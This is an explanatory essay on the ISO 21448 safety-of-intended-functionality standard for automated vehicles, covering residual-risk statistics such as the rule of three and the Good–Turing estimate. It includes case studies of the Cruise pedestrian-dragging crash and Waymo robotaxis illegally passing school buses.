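Car makers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. It rests on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. That assumption is unreliable for cars that interpret their surroundings with cameras and software.

Suppose a car is driving itself towards a low sun. Glare washes out the camera image, so the software does not detect a stopped lorry and the car does not brake. Nothing has broken, so fitting an identical new camera would not help. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if nobody decided what the car should do when glare washes out the image, or in performance, if the camera and software cannot cope with light they were specified to handle.

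The low sun is the triggering condition, the feature of the driving scenario that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. Whether anybody is hurt also depends on whether the lorry is there and whether a driver brakes in time. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but not deliberate tampering or cyberattacks.

### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

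| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the residual risk is acceptable. When a test driver discovers the glare problem, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, a step called recognition. If the engineers then add a radar that detects the lorry in any light, the problem moves to Area 1.

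Area 2 contains both resolved and unresolved hazards. A developer may know that glare can hide a lorry but not whether this happens once a day or once in ten years. The diagram has no place to record evidence of how often a hazard occurs, so the team still needs a hazard log.

Some measures shrink Area 3 without anyone identifying the scenarios in it. The new radar also helps with reflections from wet roads and glass buildings that no engineer has listed, so those scenarios move from Area 3 to Area 4. Keeping the system off city streets has a similar effect.

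*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team that finds 500 scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres has shrunk Area 3 but made the car hardly any safer.

### From specification to release

Clauses 5 to 12 of the 2022 edition cover broadly the same subjects as those of its predecessor, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which ISO has since withdrawn. The 2019 edition includes a worked example of an automatic emergency brake that uses radar to detect an imminent collision.

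Clause 5 covers the specification, in which the team describes what the system should do, where it should work, its sensors and their known limitations. The team updates this description each time the later steps reveal something new.

In clause 6 the team identifies hazards by their consequences, without yet considering causes. For example, if a car's emergency brake operates when nothing is in the way, the car behind may run into that car. The team also sets a target for the tests. ISO suggests, as one option, the principle "globally at least as good", which requires that the total risk not be significantly higher than that of comparable systems. The risk from one hazard may then rise if others fall enough to compensate. This is reasonable for the total risk, but here the driver behind takes on a new risk for the benefit of the people in the braking car.

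ISO derives an example target from accident statistics. If *D* is the average distance that cars travel between rear-end collisions, *P* is the share of false brakings that end in a collision, and *C* is a safety factor, then the required average distance between false brakings is

*C* × *P* × *D*

ISO estimates *P* by simulating one car following another, with varying gaps and reaction times. If, to use invented figures, *D* is 10 million kilometres, *P* is 5 per cent and *C* is 2, the brake may operate falsely at most once per million kilometres.

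Clause 7 deals with causes, which engineers look for by working forwards from the known limits of each component and backwards from conditions on the road. Radar can misidentify a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can as an obstacle, and a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors. To accept a triggering condition without a design change, the team must show that the rate of hazardous events is below the target and that no particular place or object makes the car fail every time. The second requirement protects people whose risk is above the average, such as a commuter whose car brakes hard at the same metal bridge every morning.

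Clause 8 covers design changes. The team can improve a sensor, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. For example, when the afternoon sun blinds a camera, the car may continue with radar but with less authority to act. ISO limits how hard or how long the emergency brake can be applied.

Clause 9 sets out the test plan, and clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios. In the worked example, the engineers eliminate every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. They accept this cause on the "assumption" that a can rarely moves in front of a car. This is the kind of explicit assumption that worried Leong, and the engineers could check it with little effort by counting cans in recordings from test drives.

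Clause 11 of ISO 21448 covers the search for unknown scenarios. ISO's suggestions include long road tests, simulations with random inputs, and trials in places as different as Naples, Bangkok and Las Vegas at night, which has many more lights than a normal road. ISO also suggests telling drivers that they are testing the car's sound system, presumably so that they drive as usual. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no figures for the acceptable number or frequency of hazardous scenarios.

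Clause 12 covers the decision whether to release the system. The 2019 edition allows acceptance if the tests covered all the intended uses, the car can reach a safe fallback state, and nobody observed unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If the tests did reveal such behaviour, the team can seek conditional acceptance by arguing that the risk is not unreasonable, and it must show this by a specified date. That date is a trigger point and, like the launch constraint on the Shuttle, depends on someone enforcing it.

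The 2022 edition adds clause 13, on monitoring after release. The clause includes a process for evaluating and resolving problems that appear in the field, which gives manufacturers a routine way to reopen the assessment of a hazard.

Only the stated objectives in the 2019 text are compulsory, and a manufacturer can claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it has met them. Since the objectives contain no numerical limit, the quality of the argument matters much more than the claim of compliance.

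### A highway chauffeur

In a study for the US Department of Transportation, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 edition to a generic "highway chauffeur", a system that drives by itself on divided highways while a person remains ready to take over when asked.

The analysts identified four hazards: leaving the lane or road, moving into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They then found 59 triggering events from the limits of sensors, software and other parts of the system, and 22 from foreseeable misuse. They proposed 126 countermeasures.

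To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 variables describing roads, weather and behaviour, many of them from the American database of fatal crashes. From one variable, a swerving vehicle, they identified a hazard. Where lane markings are missing, a highway chauffeur may follow the car in front, and it will weave if that car does. The proposed remedy is to compare the leading car's path with surrounding landmarks. They identified another hazard by considering crosswinds. A camera cannot detect wind or black ice, but the system can check whether the car is following its planned path.

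These are largely unknown knowns, as in the DyPASI searches, because the crash database already recorded the swerving and the wind. The database is a weaker guide to conditions that fool only machines, such as a manhole cover that an automated system mistakes for a lorry, because these rarely cause human drivers to crash.

Becker and colleagues did no simulation or testing, so the 81 triggering events are recognised but unresolved. The experts they interviewed thought developers were unlikely ever to clear Area 3 completely. They said road tests find its scenarios by chance, but engineers can then explore variations of each new scenario in simulation.

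### Incomplete models as a separate kind of uncertainty

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) call the contents of Area 3 ontological uncertainty, a third type alongside aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. It occurs when a model leaves out something relevant without its makers knowing.

They illustrate this with a universe of two planets. If an astronomer has made few observations, or treats a lumpy planet as a point, the predictions will be slightly off, and better data or a finer model will improve them. But if there is also an undiscovered third planet, the two known planets will move in ways the model does not allow. Measuring those two more often will not fix the model, because somebody has to add the third planet to it.

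Gansch and Adee, of the car supplier Bosch, admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. Nuclear engineers already use the term "completeness uncertainty" for much of what ontological uncertainty covers, although their term also includes deliberate omissions.

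Naming ontological uncertainty separately is useful because the remedies differ. Gansch and Adee list four: prevention, such as restricting where the car may drive; removal, through analysis before release and observation afterwards; tolerance, such as using sensors with different weaknesses; and forecasting how much uncertainty remains. They doubt that tolerance helps much with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only what they know, and they prefer observation in use. That may be too pessimistic, since a radar added to cope with low sun will also cope with some kinds of glare that nobody foresaw.

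Their example of removal is a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. The engineers suspect that other things exist, so they add an "unknown" category to the analysis and assume that 60 per cent of objects are cars, 30 per cent pedestrians and 10 per cent unknown. The classifier reports nothing for 4.5 per cent of cars, 4.5 per cent of pedestrians and 70 per cent of unknown objects. When there is an object but the classifier reports nothing, the probability that the object is of an unknown type is

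(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.07 / 0.1105

or about 63 per cent. (Their probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9, but the missing tenth hardly changes the answer.) So the engineers should examine the missed objects first if they want to find a new category.

The 10 per cent figure is the weak point because it is an assumption. Adding an "unknown" category is a good way to admit that the list is incomplete, but the engineers still need evidence of how much is missing.

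### The rule of three

Testing provides some of that evidence even when it finds nothing. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives, for large *n*,

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if a car passes 3,000 people at sunset and detects every one, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000. If the miss rate were higher, they would probably have seen a miss.

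ISO gives the equivalent formula for driving. To show with confidence *α* that the rate of unintended behaviour is at most *λ* per kilometre, the car must drive a distance *τ* without any:

*τ* = −ln(1 − *α*) / *λ*

The 2019 edition has "greater than or equal to" for the rate, apparently by mistake. At 95 per cent confidence, *τ* is about 3 / *λ*, which is why the airport shuttle needed 3 million hours without an accident. The emergency brake's target is one false braking per million kilometres, so it needs 3 million kilometres without one. After only 1 million kilometres without a false braking, the confidence would be 63 per cent.

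The best-known use of this reasoning comes from RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Three thousand automated taxis each covering 50,000 miles a year would need less than two years, but they would expose the public to the risk before the operator had finished measuring it.

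Allowing one death in the test raises the total distance needed from 3 / *λ* to about 4.7 / *λ*, or 435 million miles. ISO likewise warns that if a problem occurs early in a test, restarting the count at zero with the original distance may not be enough.

The 275 million miles would put an upper bound on the combined risk of death from every cause on those roads, including the unknown ones in Area 3, so the engineers would not need to know the causes beforehand. But the bound applies only to the total, so they could not use it to work out what to fix.

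### The Good–Turing estimate

A different calculation uses the variety of things that the testers have seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War. Suppose a test fleet records *N* encounters and sorts them into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the inside" or "ball rolls into the road". If *N*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet seen is roughly

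*N*₁ / *N*

With 25 such types in 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 25 / 10,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

This works because 25 of the 10,000 encounters in the record are of a type that does not appear among the other 9,999. An encounter chosen at random from the record therefore has a 25 in 10,000 chance of being new compared with all the others, and the next encounter should have about the same chance of being new.

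Even at 0.25 per cent, a service of 1,000 cars that each have 20 such encounters a day will have about 50 a day of types that the test fleet never met.

Most of those will probably be harmless and belong in Area 4. To estimate the chance of meeting a hazardous one, the team can count only the once-seen types in which the car behaved dangerously. If two of the 25 were dangerous, the chance that the next encounter is both new and hazardous is about 2 / 10,000, or one in 5,000. An estimate based on a count of two is very rough, and the real figure could easily be several times higher.

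### What breaks the estimates

Both calculations are valid only if the encounters are independent, future driving has the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the test, and the car stays the same.

Test encounters are often less independent than they look. ISO observes that drivers normally repeat a small number of routes. Ten thousand encounters on one commuter road contain much less information than ten thousand spread over a country, because they repeat that road's peculiarities and include none from other roads.

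A new city changes the mixture of encounters. A Good–Turing estimate based on 10,000 encounters in Phoenix, none with snow, applies to more driving in Phoenix but not to a winter in Boston. The mixture can also change within one city, for example when it fills up with electric scooters in one summer. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe driving as an "open context" that nobody can specify completely and that shifts over time, producing conditions the designers never considered.

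After a software update, a car meets the same types of encounter as before, but it may fail in some that the old software handled. Strictly speaking, the count towards the 275 million miles starts again. Under ISO 21448, engineers retest every triggering event that has previously caused hazardous behaviour at each release. This catches old problems that have returned, but not new ones. Replaying recorded drives through the new software helps test perception, but it is less useful for testing decisions, because once the new software steers differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

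Rare, severe events are a problem even if nothing changes. A condition that occurs once in 100 million encounters has one chance in 10,000 of appearing in a sample of 10,000, so it barely affects the Good–Turing estimate. The estimate also gives a plastic bag and a child on a sledge the same weight, although a rare type may account for much of the harm.

Another weakness of the Good–Turing estimate is that it depends on how the team defines the types. If "pedestrian crossing" is one type, the fleet will soon have seen it many times, but if the team divides it by clothing, lighting, speed and angle, almost every pedestrian is unique. With broad enough types, *N*₁ falls to zero, and with narrow enough ones the estimate approaches 100 per cent. A team could therefore improve its result by merging types after seeing the data. It should fix the definitions beforehand and group together only encounters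 that test the car in the same way.

### Attempts with driving data

Researchers have tried to quantify residual risk, mostly indirectly. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes two earlier efforts. Edward Schwalb proposed a probabilistic framework that tightens the bound on residual risk as evidence comes in, and Berk and colleagues worked on the rate of perception failures, in which a car misses real objects or reports false ones. According to the paper, existing approaches lack a systematic way to identify and quantify the relevant factors.

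*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) comes closer to a search for Area 3. It starts from a model of how scene conditions affect perception and looks for results that the model does not explain. At a significance level of 5 per cent, chance alone should make about 10 of 200 results look abnormal. If 30 do, the method attributes the excess to a missing triggering condition and adds one to the model. In Gansch and Adee's terms, this is how an astronomer infers a third planet. An engineer still has to identify the new condition, and the method can detect a missing condition only if it has already affected the data.

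Fleet data can also show how often known scenarios occur, which matters for the emergency brake's target. But *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* warns that scenarios and triggering conditions are generally not independent, as with low sun and the evening rush on the airport shuttle. Multiplying their frequencies can therefore give a large error in how often they coincide. If glare blinds a camera 1 per cent of the time and traffic queues 5 per cent of the time, multiplying gives 0.05 per cent, but if traffic queues during half of the glare, the two coincide 0.5 per cent of the time.

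*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) makes the same point about dependence and adds that existing records of crashes, weather and road maintenance need new kinds of statistics before anyone can use them for triggering conditions. To say how often "heavy glare" occurs, engineers first need a unit for glare, a threshold for "heavy" and a reliable way to measure it. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) offers a method for finding and evaluating triggering conditions but leaves a quantitative argument about residual risk to future research. So the published work helps developers more with finding hazardous scenarios than with showing that few remain.

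### Whether anyone can show that the unknown is small

ISO 21448 calls for an argument that Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, is "sufficiently small". Critics doubt that such an argument is possible. Their case is strongest when the danger comes from a great many rare conditions, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls a heavy tail. The paper warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might then cost more than any developer could afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looked good.

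Two invented cars show the difference. Each behaves dangerously once per 100,000 kilometres, and each drives 3 million kilometres in testing.

| | Few common causes | Many rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each one | Once per million km | Once per billion km |
| Dangerous events in the test | About 30 | About 30 |
| Conditions found | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
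| Conditions seen exactly once | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| Rate after fixing all those found | Once per 2 million km | Once per 100,000 km |

Both teams see about 30 events and repair every cause they find. The first team's car becomes twenty times safer, while the second team's hardly improves, even though the second team would look more productive on a list of completed repairs.

The table also partly answers the critics. The teams can tell which situation they are in by counting the conditions that occurred only once. Dividing that count by the distance driven gives almost exactly the rate that remains after the repairs, which is 1.5 in 3 million kilometres for one car and 30 in 3 million for the other. So a developer can have evidence about hazards that nobody has found, if the fleet drives far enough to encounter some hazards and the repairs create no new ones. For a system with a heavy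 tail, this evidence will show before release that the unknown part is large.

Defenders of the standard can also answer that ISO 21448 requires an acceptable residual risk, not an empty Area 3. A developer can put an upper bound on the total risk without identifying its causes, as the RAND calculation does. Earlier evidence can shorten the required test distance if the assessors state how confident they are, as in the bound of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. And a developer can restrict the car to fewer roads and lower speeds, which removes many unknown scenarios and makes the rest less harmful.

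These replies refute the claim that nothing can be known about the unknown, but they do not justify releasing a frequently updated car in many cities after a few million kilometres of testing. For fatal accidents, that is about a hundred times too little evidence, and simulation alone cannot make up the difference because engineers can simulate only what they have thought to include.

The remaining option is monitoring after release, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* treats as essential alongside improvement during development. Gansch and Adee favour it for ontological uncertainty. Its drawback is that passengers and pedestrians are the first to encounter the remaining hazards, as happened with Cruise and Waymo robotaxis. This is a reason to start with a small fleet and to decide before launch which events will halt its expansion.

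## Robotaxis: hazards found after release

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were each running robotaxis on American streets when a serious hazard in their cars became known. A Cruise car could drive on after a collision with a person trapped underneath it, and a Waymo car could pass a stopped school bus while children were getting on or off. Both companies monitored their cars in service, as clause 13 of ISO 21448 expects, so each had a chance to catch its hazard early.

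### The San Francisco crash

Most of the public evidence about the Cruise crash is in two reports that Cruise and General Motors commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what employees knew and what they told regulators. It interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with the California Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two accounts into one timeline and added safety lessons, which both firms had treated as outside their scope. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

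On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
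| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her completely |
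| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Her body was holding back one of the car's wheels, and the car stopped when it did only because its software detected that the wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

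### How a safety manoeuvre became the hazard

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a car standing in a traffic lane after a collision blocks the road and may cause another crash. Cruise therefore designed its cars to pull over in many cases and to stay put in others. The software chose between the two based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

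The software classified this collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, Exponent found that the car drove on because the software had wrongly located the woman, the point of impact on the car and the car itself. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so in ISO 21448 terms this was a functional insufficiency. The car's body had partly hidden the woman from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The choice of manoeuvre therefore depended on information that was least reliable just after a collision, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

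A short wait would probably have prevented the dragging, since the remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends such a wait after any crash with a pedestrian. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, because stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked San Francisco traffic. The design is consistent with his suspicion.

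An analyst applying STPA to the command "pull over" would have had to ask when it could do harm. A fairly obvious answer is when a person is under the car, which can happen in many ways, so nobody had to foresee the Nissan's involvement to recognise the hazard. The sequence of events was certainly strange, and Cruise staff described the demand that the car track a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

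### Who knew about the dragging

The contractors working as remote assistants saw and heard the collision almost at once, but Cruise's incident team labelled it minor twenty minutes later and raised it to the top severity level only after two hours. The company had a written plan for such events, but staff set it aside as "too manually intensive". Its crisis team learned of the dragging at 3:45 the next morning by looking through the data.

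More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the fleet, said it had found out from another agency. For the department, the hazard was an unknown known, since the company it supervised had the evidence.

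Cruise meanwhile kept its cars on the road. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and cited the fleet's overall safety record. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet on 26 October. The event may have been rare, as the chief executive said, but the company had no estimate of how rare until the day of the pause.

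### Estimating a rate from one crash

In a filing dated 2 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average, based on about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running many simulations. The filing does not include the calculation or the fleet's mileage.

Cruise's range spans a factor of ten, which is too narrow to have come from one crash alone. If the fleet had driven, say, 5 million miles without a human driver, the 95 per cent interval for a single event would run from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, a factor of more than 200. The additional precision had to come from the driving data and the simulations.

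One way to get such a figure is to multiply three others, as the engineers of the airport shuttle did with two: how often the cars are in or near a collision with a pedestrian, how often that leaves the person low on the ground in the car's path, and how often the software then pulls over. Driving records can help estimate how often the collisions happen, and simulation can help estimate how often the software pulls over. How often a person ends up on the ground in front of the car is much harder to estimate, because even a large archive may contain no examples. Engineers then have to choose which positions and angles to simulate, and the answer depends on their choices.

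If such collisions happened once per 10 million miles, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have had a 39 per cent chance of at least one. At one per 100 million miles, the chance would have been 5 per cent. The crash therefore favours the pessimistic end of Cruise's range, but less strongly than these figures suggest, because Cruise studied this hazard only after it had caused a crash. In a fleet with a heavy tail of such hazards, engineers could truthfully call each type of crash extremely rare even if crashes were frequent overall.

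The estimate also gives a rough check on the decision to keep driving. If the fleet covered a million miles in the 24 days before the pause, the chance of a repeat was about 1 to 10 per cent. With a larger fleet, a repeat would have been likely much sooner. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, Cruise's estimate implies one such collision every five to fifty weeks.

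Cruise wrote that with its new software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but that is a test of only one known scenario. The recall also covered only what the car did after a collision, although Koopman identifies several earlier failures, such as accelerating towards a woman in a crosswalk and braking late when she entered the lane. NHTSA's own inquiry was broader, investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It had received reports of two crashes and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

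### Waymo and the school buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and to wait until it has finished. The danger to children was therefore known, and developers could read the rule in the traffic code. But Waymo did not recognise that an update to its software would make its cars break that rule.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path. As with Cruise, a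 feature meant to keep the car from obstructing others moved it when it should have stayed still. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a review of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed the stop arm. Waymo only later identified this as the first known case. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and along its side, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report about the Atlanta incident. Given the fleet's mileage, NHTSA judged that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was high.

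The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. By the time the district wrote to NHTSA in November, it had found 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that passes were increasing, and they traced the cause in October. The company's Field Safety Committee, which can order a change outside the normal release schedule, approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo's monitoring had caught an early event, but outsiders made the problem public and showed how often it was happening in one city. It is unclear from the filing how much the outside attention sped up the fix.

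### A fix and further violations

In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin district that software updates were in place. Government Technology quotes the district's lawyer as replying that five of the 19 passes had happened after that letter. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since installation took until 17 November. But Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district recorded another pass after Waymo had told it on 17 November that the problem was fixed. On 4 December the district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

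Waymo's Safety Board had decided on a recall two days earlier. The filing of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Waymo and the district met that month to collect data on the buses' light patterns. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

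One of them had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations it cannot enforce, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waiting for remote confirmation might have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it failed here because the assistant gave the wrong answer.

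On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents identified in its first investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

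In hazard-log terms, Waymo had removed one causal factor and marked the whole hazard as closed. There were early signs of other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

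A better test of whether the hazard was closed would have been a long run of school-bus encounters without a violation. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters with stopped buses and no violations would show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars illegally pass no more than one stopped bus in 10,000. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. At 5,000 a week, the test would have taken six weeks, and the violations that Austin recorded after the fix would have ended it early. Waymo would then have had to tell the district that the hazard was still open.

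### The argument for driving on

Waymo defended its decision to keep operating by saying that nobody had been hit and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers are a low standard for comparison, since they often pass school buses illegally. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said that people in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 of these violations a year. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

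This comparison depends, though, on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met stopped buses. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, 10,000 violations come to roughly 280 a week. Waymo's 24 violations over about 19 school weeks come to 1.3 a week, or about one for every 220 by human drivers. Waymo's cars were therefore doing better than people only if they made up more than about one in 220 of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin, a share Waymo did not give in its public statements. Its claim was also about the software after the fix, and the public evidence on that software was only a few weeks old when Waymo first made the claim.

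The district asked for a pause only in the mornings and afternoons of school days, which is much less than a shutdown. Waymo has accepted partial restrictions for other hazards. It restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy for cars that entered construction zones, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a hazard for which Waymo had given the whole fleet an interim remedy. The school-day pause would have been a similar restriction, and a sensible one at least until Waymo had counted enough encounters to know whether the fix worked.

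### What the overall crash record covers

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 per cent fewer crashes involving pedestrians. These figures are the company's own, but the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so they rest on far more data than any single incident. Two dozen illegal passes without a collision do not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers overall.

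But the record is weak evidence about the school buses. The fleet drove the 100 million miles before the August release, so they can't show what that release would do. A crash count also leaves out the times a car passed a school bus and no child happened to step into the road. And an average can hide a higher risk to a small group of people. If one in a hundred pedestrian injuries happened around school buses, a fleet that tripled the risk there and cut it by 92 per cent everywhere else would still reduce total pedestrian injuries by 89 per cent.

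Single crashes are hard to interpret even with good data. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child on her way to school who had run out from behind a double-parked car. She suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is an advantage if both start at 17 mph, but a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

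### Finding hazards on public roads

Koopman argues that Cruise removed the human safety supervisors from its cars too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, despite ample warning from earlier incidents in which its cars obstructed emergency crews. A supervisor could have slowed down when the woman stopped in traffic, and would almost certainly have prevented the dragging.

Supervised driving would not necessarily have found the hazard sooner. The hundred nonstop test cars in RAND's example would cover about 22 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, they would have this kind of collision once every six months to five years. But a supervisor in the car could have kept it stopped after the collision. Supervisors are expensive, and no company could keep using them until every rare hazard had appeared.

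The school-bus failure was far more common, and Waymo could have looked for it before the public encountered it. The law already specified the test, which was to put a car in front of a bus with its lights flashing and see whether the car waits. Waymo tested its cars with the Austin district's buses in December 2025, more than three months after it had released the faulty software.

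## An AI system for sepsis treatment: from named hazards to measured ones

Waymo could have taken its school-bus test from the traffic code, but doctors have no comparable rule for dosing patients with sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital.

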